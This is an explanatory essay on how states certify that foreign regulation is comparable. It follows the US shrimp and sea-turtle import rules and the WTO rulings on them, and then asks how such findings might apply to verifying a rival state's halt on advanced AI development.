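# Certifying that another country's regulation is comparable, from shrimp and sea turtles to data protection and AI halts

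## What it means to certify another country's rules

Some laws grant foreigners a benefit, such as market entry or a free flow of data, only after an official has found that their own country's rules are good enough. For example, Section 609, a United States law from 1989, bars wild-caught shrimp from any country that the government has not certified as protecting sea turtles. Shrimp trawlers catch and drown turtles by accident, so American trawlers must generally carry a turtle excluder device (TED), a grid and escape opening in the net that lets turtles out.

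In 2026 the United States allows imports of trawled shrimp from Ecuador but not from India because, of the two, only Ecuador appears in the State Department's *Annual Determination and Certification of Shrimp-Harvesting Nations* (2026), which took effect that April. India may still export farmed shrimp to the United States.

A comparability finding separates the two containers. It is an official decision that foreign rules, or their results, match one's own closely enough. It is called certification for shrimp, adequacy for data protection and equivalence in finance, but every such finding has five parts: a decision-maker, a test, a body of evidence, a unit of recognition and a legal consequence. The unit of recognition is what the finding covers, which may be a whole country, a sector, a fishery, a firm or a single shipment. The certifying state is the state that makes the finding, or the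 EU where the EU makes it.

| | Who judges | Test | Evidence | Unit of recognition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp (US) | State Department | Turtle rules and accidental catch comparable to those of the US, or fishing that poses no threat to turtles | Foreign law and records, visits by US officials | Country or fishery | Wild-caught shrimp may enter |
| Marine mammals (US) | NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency | Rules comparable in effectiveness to US rules | Foreign government's application, with data on accidental deaths and injuries | Fishery | Fish from that fishery may enter |
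| Data protection (EU) | European Commission | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's | Foreign law and practice, including state access to data | Country, territory or sector | Personal data may flow without further safeguards |
| Financial markets (EU) | European Commission | Varies by statute; usually binding rules, real supervision and similar results | Foreign rules and supervisory practice, often with advice from EU regulators | A country's regime for one kind of firm or market | Foreign firms, or EU firms dealing with them, face fewer EU requirements |

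In the table, "comparable in effectiveness" means that foreign rules may differ in form if they achieve a similar result. "Essentially equivalent", a phrase from the EU's Court of Justice, means that foreign data protection rules must give people the same level of protection in substance as EU law, though they need not copy it.

For shrimp, a country can be certified in either of two ways. It can show both that its regulatory programme is comparable to the American one and that its vessels catch turtles at a comparable average rate, or it can show that its fishing environment does not threaten turtles. Of the 36 nations that the State Department certified in 2026, only twelve passed the first way. The other 24 passed because their shrimp fishing poses little threat to turtles, whatever their laws. Sixteen of them fish for shrimp only in cold water, where turtles are scarce. In the other eight,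 and in Hong Kong, which was also certified, fishers work from small boats and haul the nets by hand, or use other methods that don't harm turtles.

Recognition can also cover a single fishery instead of a whole country. Australia has no national certification, yet shrimp from four Australian fisheries may enter the United States, as may shrimp that Japanese fishers catch with baskets in Hokkaido. American officials still rely on the foreign government, though for a narrower set of facts. Before shrimp from a TED-using fishery in an uncertified country can enter, the State Department must determine that the country's government has adequate procedures to monitor the devices and keep the export declarations accurate. An official of that government then signs the declaration for each shipment.

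### Equivalence, mutual recognition and harmonisation

A state normally makes a comparability finding unilaterally, and the other country need not do anything in return. In a review from the 2010s, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that studies economic policy, classified several other arrangements that look similar but work differently.

Mutual recognition of rules is the most ambitious arrangement. Each country accepts goods made under the other's rules by default, and exceptions are hard to get. Under equivalence, goods can't enter until the importing country approves them, often case by case. The OECD found only two examples of mutual recognition of rules, the EU's internal market and the scheme between Australia and New Zealand, and attributed both to unusually deep economic integration under common institutions.

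Despite its name, a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is much narrower, because it recognises the other country's testers but not its rules. A laboratory in country A may test a radio against country B's requirements, and B accepts the certificate without testing the radio again. B does not judge A's own radio rules. Even this has proved hard. The United States and the EU negotiated an MRA in the 1990s for six sectors, but by the time of the OECD's review only two of them worked, covering about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected. Medicines were among the failures. The two sides concluded a new agreement on the manufacture of medicines in 2017 (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024, *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*), so even allies needed about two decades to agree on factory standards.

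Harmonisation removes the need to compare rules by making them the same, usually through an international standard that both countries adopt. The other country may still fail to enforce the shared rule. A treaty with inspections addresses that too, because the parties accept a common duty and let inspectors check that it is met, as they do at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

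### Why states certify

Comparability findings appeal mainly because a country can make them without the other country's agreement, which harmonisation, mutual recognition and inspection treaties all require. Although Congress cannot order an Indian trawler to fit a turtle excluder device, it can decide what enters American ports, and India can then decide whether the American market is worth the cost of the devices.

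OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* lists problems, from pandemics to tax evasion, that a country acting alone can fail to solve because its regulators' reach stops at the border. It also describes drawbacks to cooperation. A country may end up with rules that suit it less well, and it may lose some sovereignty or feel that it has. A country that unilaterally certifies another's rules avoids most of these drawbacks. They fall instead on the country being judged, which must change its rules or go without certification.

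The leverage depends on how much the other side wants the benefit, though. A fleet that doesn't sell to Americans loses nothing when the State Department refuses to certify it, and can keep using nets that kill turtles.

Another motive is commercial. American shrimpers who have paid for TEDs do not want to compete with foreign shrimpers who have not, and Delev and Greaves Siew point to similar pressure from domestic producers when governments refuse to recognise foreign food rules. The same import ban can protect both turtles and shrimpers, and much of the relevant trade law exists to distinguish between these two purposes.

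### The trade law in outline

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the relevant treaties. The basic one for goods is the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), while data and financial services mostly fall under a separate treaty on services. Article XI of the GATT forbids members to ban or restrict imports except through duties, taxes or other charges. Quotas and licences count as restrictions, and so does a ban that ends once a certificate is provided. The article also covers exports, so it applies to a government that refuses to sell advanced chips abroad as well as to one that refuses to buy shrimp.

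Article XX then lists ten grounds that can excuse a breach. Paragraph (g), the relevant one for turtles, covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", provided the country imposing them also restricts production or consumption at home. A country that let its own fleet drown turtles while turning away foreign shrimp could not rely on paragraph (g).

To defend a measure under Article XX, a country must show that the measure's purpose fits one of the article's paragraphs and that the way officials apply it satisfies the article's opening words, which lawyers call the chapeau. The chapeau forbids applying an otherwise permitted measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade. This is the harder test for certification, because a government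 that certifies Ecuador and refuses India is deliberately discriminating between them and needs a defensible reason. The WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, worked out what counts as such a reason in its shrimp reports of 1998 and 2001. *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017) reprints both reports.

Computer chips have little to do with conserving turtles or other natural resources, so a government that restricted trade in chips to enforce rules on AI would more likely turn to Article XXI. That article lets a member take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or goods that supply a military, or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations. It separately allows action to meet duties under the UN Charter.

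Two other WTO treaties explicitly address equivalence, and one is much stronger than the other. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS) governs food safety and animal and plant health. Under Article 4, an importing country "shall accept" another country's different measures as equivalent if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's appropriate level of protection, meaning the degree of safety the importer has chosen. The exporter must give the importer reasonable access, on request, for inspection and testing. The agreement covers only risks inside the importer's own territory, which is one reason measures to protect turtles in Indian waters fall under the GATT instead.

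Article 4 appears to impose a strong duty, but Delev and Greaves Siew count thirty-six recognition decisions since 1995 and only eleven formal notifications to the responsible WTO committee. Earlier writers blamed the complexity of proving equivalence. Delev and Greaves Siew blame the article's structure, which puts the burden of proof on the exporter and so in effect gives the importer a right to refuse until the exporter has met it. The importer also has a reason to delay, because a country that recognises one partner must be ready to treat others alike when they bring equally good evidence. The two explanations could both be true, but the structural one is more troubling because better guidelines can reduce complexity but do little for an exporter whose evidence the importer does not trust. Delev and Greaves Siew conclude that trust between regulators has to come first.

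Delev and Greaves Siew also ask what the exporter has to match when the importing country's own rules fall short of the level of protection it proclaims. On one reading of a WTO ruling about Australian salmon, foreign rules that protect just as well as the importer's could still fail because they miss the proclaimed level. Delev and Greaves Siew argue that matching what the importer's own measures achieve should be enough, and they can cite the WTO committee's guidance and the negotiating history in support. This seems right, because otherwise any country could shut out foreign goods by proclaiming a level of protection that it does not meet itself.

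The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT), which covers product regulations outside food and health, requires much less. Under Article 2.7, members "shall give positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that these fulfil the objectives of their own. A country that considers a foreign regulation and then declines to accept it has probably complied. Governments seem to prefer this weaker obligation. Britain and India put nearly the same words into their trade agreement. An OECD review of 99 regional trade agreements found that about a third promoted this kind of equivalence, usually in best-endeavours terms.

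### A halt that depends on a rival's halt

An AI halt legally bans or suspends the development of AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. A state might be willing to halt only if its main rival does too, for fear of falling behind. Someone in that state would then have to determine that the rival's halt is comparable, and keep checking that it remains so for as long as the halt lasts. Some AI laws already address foreign rules, but far more would depend on this finding than on most.

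A finding that a rival's AI halt is comparable would have the same five parts as a finding about shrimp, but its consequence would fall on the certifying state's own developers. When the State Department wrongly certifies a fleet, turtles die and some American shrimpers lose sales. A state that wrongly certified a rival's halt would hold back its own developers while the rival's carried on. Wrongly refusing to certify is no safer, because it would restart a race that both sides had stopped.

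Certifying an AI halt raises the same question as the salmon case. The certifying state could require a rival's halt to match what its own law promises, or only what it manages to enforce on its own companies. Most shrimp nations qualify by an easier route, but for AI that route is open only to countries that matter little to a halt. A country without enough chips to train a system above the threshold could qualify, like a shrimp nation that fishes in cold water, but the rival whose halt is in doubt has enough chips.

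The comparison between shrimp and AI halts is weakest on evidence. A shrimp exporter has good reason to let inspectors aboard because it wants the sale. A rival state might keep its halt and still refuse inspectors, because the same buildings hold military and commercial secrets. Intrusive verification means checks that need the other state's consent to enter sites or to examine chips, code, records or staff. Outside evidence is what a certifying state can learn without such access, from published law, trade records, satellite images, power use, product releases and intelligence. If the rival withholds consent, the certifying state has to decide on outside evidence alone or decline to make the finding. It is an open question how good that evidence would have to be before a state could responsibly make its own halt depend on it.

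## How the WTO shrimp and turtle rulings shaped the legal test

How much evidence an official needs depends on what the official has to prove. For shrimp, Congress required the other country's regulation to be "comparable" to the American one but did not define the word. The State Department at first took it to mean that the other country must have the same rule as the United States. In 1998 four Asian shrimp-exporting countries won a case against the United States at the WTO. The department then agreed, with no change to the statute, to consider other methods if they protected turtles equally well.

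### How "comparable" came to mean "the same"

Under Section 609(b)(2), which OMB.report's *Section 609 Legal Authorities* reprints, a country escapes the import ban if the president certifies to Congress each year that:

- (A) its government has supplied "documentary evidence of the adoption of a regulatory program" on the accidental catch of turtles that is "comparable to that of the United States"; and
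- (B) the average rate at which its vessels catch turtles is "comparable to the average rate" for American vessels; or
- (C) its "particular fishing environment" poses no threat to turtles.

An official can check much of (A) by reading foreign law, but applying (B) literally requires someone to count the turtles caught in nets. The State Department (2026) still restates this test in its annual notice.

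The department's guidelines of 1991 and 1993 applied the test only to fourteen countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, from Mexico to Brazil, because the department believed Congress meant to cover only those countries. They had three years, until May 1994, to require TEDs on all their commercial shrimp trawlers. Earth Island Institute, an American environmental group, sued. In December 1995 Judge Thomas Aquilino of the US Court of International Trade held that the ban covered shrimp from every foreign country, and the court ordered the department to apply it worldwide by 1 May 1996. The department asked for more time, but the court refused, and the department published new guidelines on 19 April.

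Those guidelines, the State Department's *Revised Notice of Guidelines for Determining Comparability of Foreign Programs* (1996), required a foreign government to mandate TEDs at all times on every commercial trawler working where turtles were likely to be. The government could allow only exceptions like those the United States made, and it needed a "credible enforcement effort". The guidelines already used the phrase "comparable in effectiveness", but they used it to describe the devices, so a country could choose a different design of TED but could not use something other than a TED.

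Under the guidelines, a country that required TEDs in the American manner also met condition (B), because officials deemed its turtle catch rate comparable without measuring it. Officials were also supposed to consider other protection, such as guarding nesting beaches, but they admitted at the WTO that they looked only for a TED rule or one of the few American exceptions. They explained that the TED was the "only one way of effectively protecting sea turtles" they knew of.

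### Why the ban had a legitimate purpose

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO in October 1996. A panel, the WTO's court of first instance, ruled for them in May 1998, reasoning that measures of this type threatened the multilateral trading system. The United States appealed.

In *United States – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning. It reasoned that governments relying on Article XX often make access to their market depend on the exporting country's policies. If that alone disqualified a measure, most of the exceptions in Article XX would be useless. This is the most important holding for anyone drafting a certification law, because it means trade law does not forbid certification as such.

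The Appellate Body then asked whether the ban fell under paragraph (g), on conserving exhaustible natural resources. India, Pakistan and Thailand argued that "exhaustible" covered resources such as minerals but not animals, because animals reproduce. The Appellate Body replied that people can still wipe out a species, and that it had to read a phrase from the 1940s in light of present concern for the environment. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, listed all seven species of sea turtle as threatened with extinction, so it was hard to deny that turtles are exhaustible.

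The five species that Section 609 protects all occur in American waters, although not every population visits them. The Appellate Body found this a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States, and declined to decide whether paragraph (g) has any territorial limit. A country that wanted to protect an animal living wholly in another country's waters would therefore have a harder case.

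The ban also had to relate to conservation. Its exemptions for farmed shrimp, shrimp from waters without turtles and shrimp caught by hand with traditional methods helped the United States meet this test. The ban targeted mechanised trawling, which everyone agreed was a significant cause of turtle deaths. American trawlers also had to use TEDs, so the measure met the requirement that a country restrict its own producers.

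### Why the certification failed anyway

The United States argued that a good conservation reason for treating countries differently was also enough to satisfy the chapeau. The Appellate Body disagreed, because it had already examined the measure's purpose under paragraph (g) and the chapeau concerned how officials applied the measure. It found fault with almost everything the State Department had done in applying it.

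The WTO's Appellate Body began by reasoning that a government may impose one rule on all its own citizens but may not use an embargo to make other countries adopt "essentially the same" programme without considering how their conditions differ. It blamed this rigidity on the 1996 guidelines and the officials who applied them, because Congress appeared to have left room for flexibility.

During the case, the United States also refused shrimp from trawlers that used TEDs if they had fished in the waters of an uncertified country. The guidelines assigned shrimp to the country in whose waters it was caught, regardless of the boat's flag. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles. It inferred that the United States cared more about getting other governments to copy its rules than about protecting turtles.

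Section 609(a) also required the Secretary of State to start negotiating turtle agreements as soon as possible. The United States did so with countries in the Americas, and by 1996 they had completed the Inter-American Convention for the Protection and Conservation of Sea Turtles. It proposed nothing to the four complainants until after the ban applied to them, and then the two sides only exchanged documents. The Appellate Body took the convention as proof that the United States could have negotiated with the complainants and had chosen not to.

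The deadlines were just as uneven. The fourteen countries near the Caribbean had three years to fit TEDs, while all the others had four months from the court's order. American lawyers explained that the devices had improved in the meantime, but governments still had to pass a law and enforce it on hundreds or thousands of boats. India told the hearing that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States could not blame its own court for the short deadline, because a state is as responsible for its courts as for its ministers. American officials had also put far more effort into teaching the first fourteen countries how to use the devices.

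Finally, the State Department gave applicants no formal chance to be heard or to answer evidence against them, no written reasons, and no appeal. A country that failed found out by not seeing its name on a list in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The Appellate Body called this process "singularly informal and casual" and held that it denied exporters basic fairness.

The procedural complaint is hard to answer, and it would have been easy to avoid. The point about TED-caught shrimp is less convincing, because environmental groups later gave the State Department a reasonable answer to it. A turtle that escapes from one boat's net can drown in the next boat's, so TEDs on some boats do little good if the rest of the fleet has none. If individual boats can sell to America regardless, their government also has less reason to require TEDs on every boat. Trying to change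 the policies of whole countries may have been the best way to save turtles, and if so, the Appellate Body was wrong to treat it as a sign of a different motive.

The central holding also stretches the text of the chapeau, which refers only to countries "where the same conditions prevail" and naturally means that governments must treat similar countries alike. The Appellate Body held that officials also discriminate when they treat different countries the same way without asking whether the programme they require suits conditions abroad. There is a good case for this, since a government could otherwise base a rule on its own fleet's methods and use it to shut out everyone who fishes differently. But the Appellate Body stated the idea in one sentence and hardly argued for it.

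It also did not settle how much each fault mattered. It found "unjustifiable discrimination" in the cumulative effect of several differences in treatment, and "arbitrary discrimination" in the rigid standard and the lack of fair procedure. A government that fixed most of the faults could not tell from the report whether it had fixed enough.

### The new test and Malaysia's challenge

The State Department responded with its *Revised Guidelines for the Implementation of Section 609 of Public Law 101-162* (1999). A country could still qualify by requiring TEDs and enforcing the requirement, but it could now also qualify without them by demonstrating that it was enforcing a "comparably effective regulatory program". Officials had to take full account of any demonstrated differences between fishing conditions in that country and in the United States. They also had to explain a refusal in writing,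 after giving the country a chance to respond.

To use the alternative, a government had to support its claim with data from scientific studies, and a study of how many turtles a fishery catches had to cover at least one entire fishing season. The department said it was "presently aware of no measure or series of measures" that worked as well as requiring TEDs where boats fish among turtles with standard otter trawls, the usual kind of shrimp net. A country was still free to present evidence that the department was wrong.

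Malaysia considered this inadequate and went back to the WTO in October 2000. In *United States – Shrimp* (2001), the Appellate Body rejected both of Malaysia's main arguments.

Malaysia first argued that a country could not make imports depend on a standard it had set unilaterally, however flexible the standard. It pointed out that "comparable in effectiveness" was the State Department's own phrase from 1996, which the Appellate Body had merely repeated when describing the American system. The Appellate Body answered that requiring comparable effectiveness gives exporters "sufficient latitude" to choose a programme that suits their conditions, and that the old guidelines had not given them this latitude.

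Malaysia also complained that the new guidelines ignored its situation. It said its boats trawled for fish and caught shrimp incidentally, so any turtle deaths resulted from fish trawling. The Appellate Body replied that a law need not provide for every country individually, as long as officials can consider each country's conditions when that country applies for certification. Malaysia had never applied, so nobody knew how officials would have treated it.

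That reply is fair to the United States, but it means that the test passed largely because of its wording. The panel had found that the department was applying the new guidelines more flexibly than the old ones, but Malaysia's case did not show whether the department would ever certify a country that trawled among turtles without TEDs. The NOAA Fisheries web page for *Shrimp Import Legislation for Sea Turtle Conservation* still describes countries with comparable programmes as those that "require and enforce the use of turtle excluder devices". If officials think of the test that way, the old reading partly remains despite the new wording.

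Malaysia's other main argument was that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban imports. Otherwise, Malaysia said, any country could offer to negotiate on its own terms, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those terms anyway. The WTO's Appellate Body answered that requiring an agreement would let any country in the talks veto the ban by refusing to sign. It held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, comparable to those it had made in the Americas.

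By then the United States had made serious efforts to negotiate. It had circulated elements of a possible treaty in October 1998 and joined a series of conferences in Asia and Australia. In September 2001 a memorandum on turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia took effect. The United States had apparently wanted a binding treaty and several of the other governments had not, which shows the problem with making one country's right to act depend on whether others sign an agreement. Malaysia's concern remains, though, because a powerful country can negotiate seriously and still know that it will get what it wants if the talks fail. The Appellate Body partly addressed this concern by upholding the ban only for as long as the United States kept trying to reach an agreement.

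The Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a similar case before a panel today can still file an appeal, but the Appellate Body cannot hear it.

### The coercion objection

Critics who think the rulings let rich countries coerce poor ones can cite the Appellate Body's own words. In 1998 it said that perhaps the most conspicuous flaw in the American measure was its "intended and actual coercive effect" on foreign governments. Three years later it gave its approval, even though the ban was still in force and the American market was just as valuable. The United States still set the standard and decided who met it. A small exporter can't put the same pressure on the United States, because losing that exporter's market would do the United States little harm.

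The trade lawyer Robert Howse is among the best-known defenders of the rulings, which he has analysed alone and, in *US – Shrimp*, with the economist Damien Neven. Howse has argued that nothing in the text of Article XX rules out unilateral measures, and that earlier panels invented the ban on them. In his reading of the 1998 report, the United States went wrong by negotiating with some countries and neglecting others, and the Appellate Body did not create a general duty to negotiate before acting.

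The textual point is sound, and the Appellate Body made a similar one when it overturned the first panel. The narrow reading of the duty to negotiate is more doubtful. The Appellate Body objected to the unequal treatment, but it also criticised the United States for imposing the most severe kind of trade measure before trying diplomacy, and it quoted several international declarations against unilateral action, so a cautious government would negotiate first with everyone affected.

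The 1998 and 2001 rulings can be reconciled by separating pressure to adopt a particular method from pressure to achieve a result. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States for dictating the method, but it accepted pressure to achieve a result, at least where governments already agreed that the result was desirable. Every party to the dispute belonged to CITES, and none questioned that the others sincerely wanted to conserve turtles, so the United States was holding the exporters to a goal they professed to share. That defence would be much weaker against a country that had never accepted the goal, as might well be the case when a state wants its rival to halt AI development.

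Critics can still object that the exporters bore the cost. The United States answered in 1999 that a TED is cheap compared with fuel and other gear, and that fishers can build one from ordinary materials. The department declined a suggestion to give the devices away, preferring to spend its money on training. This is a good answer on the cost of the device, but it omits the cost of inspecting a large fleet, which the Appellate Body had stressed in 1998.

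The flexible test may even help poorer countries least. A government with a well-funded fisheries laboratory can spend a season collecting data to show that its own method works. Without such a laboratory, a government can't afford to use this legal right and will find it cheaper to copy the American rule, so it will probably do what the 1996 guidelines required. The 2001 ruling did not shift that burden. The panel had suggested that the United States, with its scientific and financial means, owed more effort than others in negotiations, but the Appellate Body rejected this, saying that good faith applies equally to all members.

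### What it costs to measure results

A test of sameness requires little work from the certifying state. Officials read the foreign law and check that it is enforced, which for shrimp usually meant a visit even before 1998. If the country requires TEDs and its boats carry them, officials are largely done, and they don't have to find out how many turtles survive.

Once a country can qualify with a different method, officials need to know what each method achieves. The State Department had promised to compare effectiveness but had no common measure of it. In 1999, one commenter told the department that properly installed TEDs release 97 percent of the turtles that enter a net, so any alternative must be 97 percent effective too. The department replied that a numerical comparison might be appropriate for other changes to fishing gear, but might not be for other methods, such as closing an area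 or a season to trawling.

Even the 97 percent figure applies only to TEDs that fishers have installed correctly, so a national programme will do worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that one American trawler in five doesn't use its TED. If turtles are spread evenly among the boats, the programme releases 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78 percent of them. It is then unclear whether a foreign programme must match 97 percent or 78, a problem that also arose in the salmon dispute. For shrimp, condition (B) favours the lower figure, because Congress referred to the rate at which American vessels catch turtles, and that includes the vessels that break the rules.

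Simply comparing catch rates would be unfair in another way. The number of turtles that a trawler catches depends on how many are in the water as well as on the net:

turtles caught per hour = turtles entering the net per hour × share that fail to escape

Two fleets could use identical TEDs that release 97 percent of turtles and still have different catch rates. If ten turtles enter the nets per thousand hours of trawling in one country's waters and a hundred do in the other's, the first fleet catches 0.3 turtles per thousand hours and the second catches 3. The second fleet would fail a literal reading of (B) although it protects turtles equally well. A country with few turtles in its waters might pass without doing anything to protect them.

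This makes the State Department's old shortcut look more sensible. Deeming catch rates comparable wherever a country required TEDs avoided penalising countries for having many turtles. The fairer comparison is between the number of turtles a fleet catches and the number it would have caught without any protection. Officials can't observe the second number while the protection is in force, so they have to estimate it from test fishing, from years before the rule or from similar waters elsewhere. A government that wants to sell shrimp has a strong incentive to choose the most flattering estimate.

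### Same rules, same effect or same level of protection

The drafter of a comparability test can require the same rules, the same effect or the same level of protection.

Requiring the same rules suits a field where regulators know of one effective measure and can easily see whether people are using it. An applicant knows exactly what to enact and can't win certification with a doubtful study. But officials may approve an exact copy of the rules that nobody enforces, or reject a better method because it looks different. When failing the test leads to a trade restriction, as it does for shrimp, the 1998 report also makes a rigid version of the test very hard to defend.

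Testing whether a foreign regulation has the same effect leaves other countries free to find methods that suit them, perhaps better ones, and the 2001 ruling supports this approach. It is worth the expense if the results occur often enough to be counted and the foreign country will share its data. Otherwise officials tend to fall back on comparing the rules themselves, as they seem to have done with turtle excluder devices (TEDs).

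The third possibility is to set a level of protection and assess whether the foreign system reaches it, as importers do under the WTO's agreement on food safety. The EU's "essentially equivalent" test for data protection is similar. A drafter might choose this approach if the domestic programme is too new to have results to compare, or if its performance varies from year to year. The level needs to be precise, and the certifying state needs to meet it too.

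The shrimp rulings push drafters to judge foreign regulation by its effect, but much of that pressure would be absent from a law on an AI halt. A state that only decides whether to keep its own developers halted is not restricting imports or exports, so the chapeau would not apply. The state could therefore insist that its rival adopt the same rule, such as the same ceiling on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system). It might still prefer a test of effect, because a rival could stop large training runs by controlling chips or giving orders to a few companies, without passing a similar law.

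Comparable effectiveness would mean something different for an AI halt. A fishery can drown some turtles and still have an acceptable average rate, but a single secret training run might defeat the purpose of a halt. The certifying state would have to satisfy itself that no such run had taken place, because it would have no rate to compare.

The 1999 guidelines combine two of these tests in a way a drafter might want to borrow. A country qualifies fairly easily if it copies the American rule and enforces it. If it prefers its own method, it has to prove that the method works. The applicant therefore pays for most of the measurement, but a rival state that had never asked for certification would have little reason to commission the studies.

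## How the United States gathers evidence on foreign shrimp fleets

The State Department makes the decisions about foreign shrimp fleets, and NOAA Fisheries, also called the National Marine Fisheries Service, supplies specialists who know how a trawl net should be rigged. Both agencies follow a procedure that the department set out in its 1999 guidelines, after the WTO found that it had treated exporters unfairly. OMB.report reprints the guidelines in full.

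### The certification year

In each annual cycle, which begins on 1 September, the department reviews every country that already has certification and any other whose government has applied in writing before that date. An applicant that claims to have a comparable programme sends copies of its laws, regulations or decrees. An agreement between the government and the fishing industry can take the place of a law if the government monitors compliance, can penalise boats that break the agreement, and can reliably confirm that the industry is following it.

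A government that protects turtles without TEDs has to supply scientific studies, and it can ask American officials to comment on a study's sample size and methods before it pays for the study. The department promises to respond in writing to new information within 120 days. It also considers evidence from scientists, international bodies and private groups with recognised expertise, so the applicant doesn't control everything that officials read.

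Between September and March, American officials try to visit each country that has applied for certification on the basis of its programme. Each visit ends with a meeting where the two governments discuss any deficiencies. By 15 March the department writes to each government that seems likely to fail, explaining why and suggesting what it could do. The government has until 15 April to send more information, and it can ask for a meeting in person. The department decides by 1 May, certifies the successful countries to Congress and publishes the list in the *Federal Register*. It must tell each country that fails why it failed and what it would need to do to pass.

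The department missed its deadline for certifying the list to Congress in 2023 and 2024, when it did so on 12 May and 23 May, but met it in the next two years. The government of a country that fails can request reconsideration at any time, and if a new visit shows that the country has corrected the problem, the department certifies it immediately. The department can also withdraw a certification partway through the year.

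### What inspectors check

A country that relies on TEDs must make "a credible enforcement effort that includes monitoring for compliance and appropriate sanctions". The guidelines don't specify how many boats a government must inspect, what share must pass or how large the fines must be. No one has to count turtles either, because the 1999 guidelines kept the earlier practice of deeming catch rates comparable. The evidence is therefore mostly foreign legal texts and the condition of the nets.

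NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing bycatch shrimp trawls through education* describes how the agency's gear specialists inspect the American fleet's nets at the dock and at sea. They try to make sure that each TED meets the specifications before a crew uses it, and sometimes repair one themselves. Abroad, the two agencies can inspect "portions of a nation's shrimp trawl fleet", but only if requested, according to NOAA Fisheries.

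Dock inspections are good evidence of how fishers have built and fitted a TED, but weaker evidence of how they use it at sea. A crew that believes the device loses shrimp could tie the escape opening shut after the inspectors leave. The host government may also know in advance where the American inspectors are going. In 2021, Mexico's agriculture ministry named four ports that the inspectors would prioritize, months before they arrived, Mexico News Daily reported.

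Because fleets know when American inspectors are coming, a failed inspection is more informative than a passed one. If many TEDs are badly fitted during an expected visit, they are unlikely to be better during the rest of the season. A fleet that passes may just have prepared well, so American officials also need to know whether the foreign government checks boats itself when no American visit is due.

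The department's annual notices omit inspection results and list all the countries with comparable programmes in one sentence that repeats the statute's wording. Some results become public through other sources. Mexico's fisheries agency announced that the country had received a 93 percent comparability rating after NOAA staff evaluated its TEDs in February and March 2026, according to eFeedLink's *Mexico renews shrimp export certification for US* (2026). American shrimpers' groups credited Guyana with a reported pass rate of 100 percent in 2023, according to National Fisherman. Mexico's rating was evidently high enough, but the guidelines contain no pass mark, so a government can't tell how far its rating could fall before it lost certification.

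### Countries that qualify without an inspection

State Department officials had to find out different things before putting a country on the 2026 list, depending on its route to certification. They also admitted shrimp from single fisheries in six uncertified nations.

| Route | Who qualified in 2026 | What officials had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable programme | Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Gabon, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Panama, Suriname | The country has rules comparable to the American ones, enforces them and has a comparable turtle catch rate |
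| Cold water | Argentina, Canada, Chile and Uruguay; Russia, Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom; seven EU countries (Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden); and New Zealand | Boats fish for shrimp only where the risk to turtles is negligible |
| Small boats or harmless methods | The Bahamas, Belize, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Fiji, Jamaica, Oman, Sri Lanka and Hong Kong | Crews of fewer than five haul their nets by hand, or fishers use other methods that don't threaten turtles |
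| Single fishery with TEDs | Three fisheries in Australia and one in French Guiana | The government monitors TEDs in that fishery and makes sure that the export forms are accurate |
| Single fishery that poses no threat | Spencer Gulf in Australia, basket fishing in Hokkaido, "mosquito" nets in South Korea, and two kinds of red shrimp from Italy and Spain | The method or the circumstances of fishing there don't endanger turtles |

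Officials can certify the cold-water countries without judging any foreign law or its enforcement. Under the guidelines, the department is to certify countries that pose no threat to sea turtles "without the need for action on the part of the government". Russia is certified on this basis. American officials don't have to trust a Russian inspector or visit a Russian port, because they can learn from other sources where turtles live and where Russian boats catch shrimp. Other American laws can still bar shrimp from a certified country.

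Most imports of wild-caught shrimp enter by this undemanding route. The United States imported 59.6 million pounds of wild-caught shrimp in 2025, according to *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026), a news release from the Southern Shrimp Alliance, a trade group for American shrimpers. Argentina and Canada supplied 36.3 million pounds of it, or about 61 percent. Mexico and Ecuador, the largest suppliers with comparable programmes, together supplied about 30 percent.

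Certifying a country because its fishers use small boats is riskier than certifying one because its waters are too cold for sea turtles, since fishing methods can change more easily than sea temperature, for example when fishers buy winches. Officials have to know how people fish and notice when their methods change. They may also be wrong about whether a method is harmless, as American shrimpers argued in the case of Peru.

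### A country, a fishery or a single shipment

Every shipment of shrimp needs a DS-2031, the Shrimp Exporter's/Importer's Declaration. If the shrimp comes from a certified country, wild or farmed, the importer marks box 7(B) and can submit the information electronically. Shrimp from an uncertified country needs a signed original on which the exporter declares that it was farmed, caught with TEDs in an approved fishery or caught by an approved harmless method. The exporter and an official of the harvesting country must sign before the shrimp leaves, and the form must stay with the shipment through any processing or transit elsewhere.

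The department counts shrimp as farmed only if it has spent at least 30 days in a pond, a rule meant to stop exporters from putting wild shrimp in a pond just before processing. But the form still depends on the word of a government whose exporters want the sale, and a customs officer can't tell by looking at a frozen shrimp whether the net that caught it had a TED. The department promised to periodically review how foreign governments verify the forms, but in 1999 it refused to let the public inspect them.

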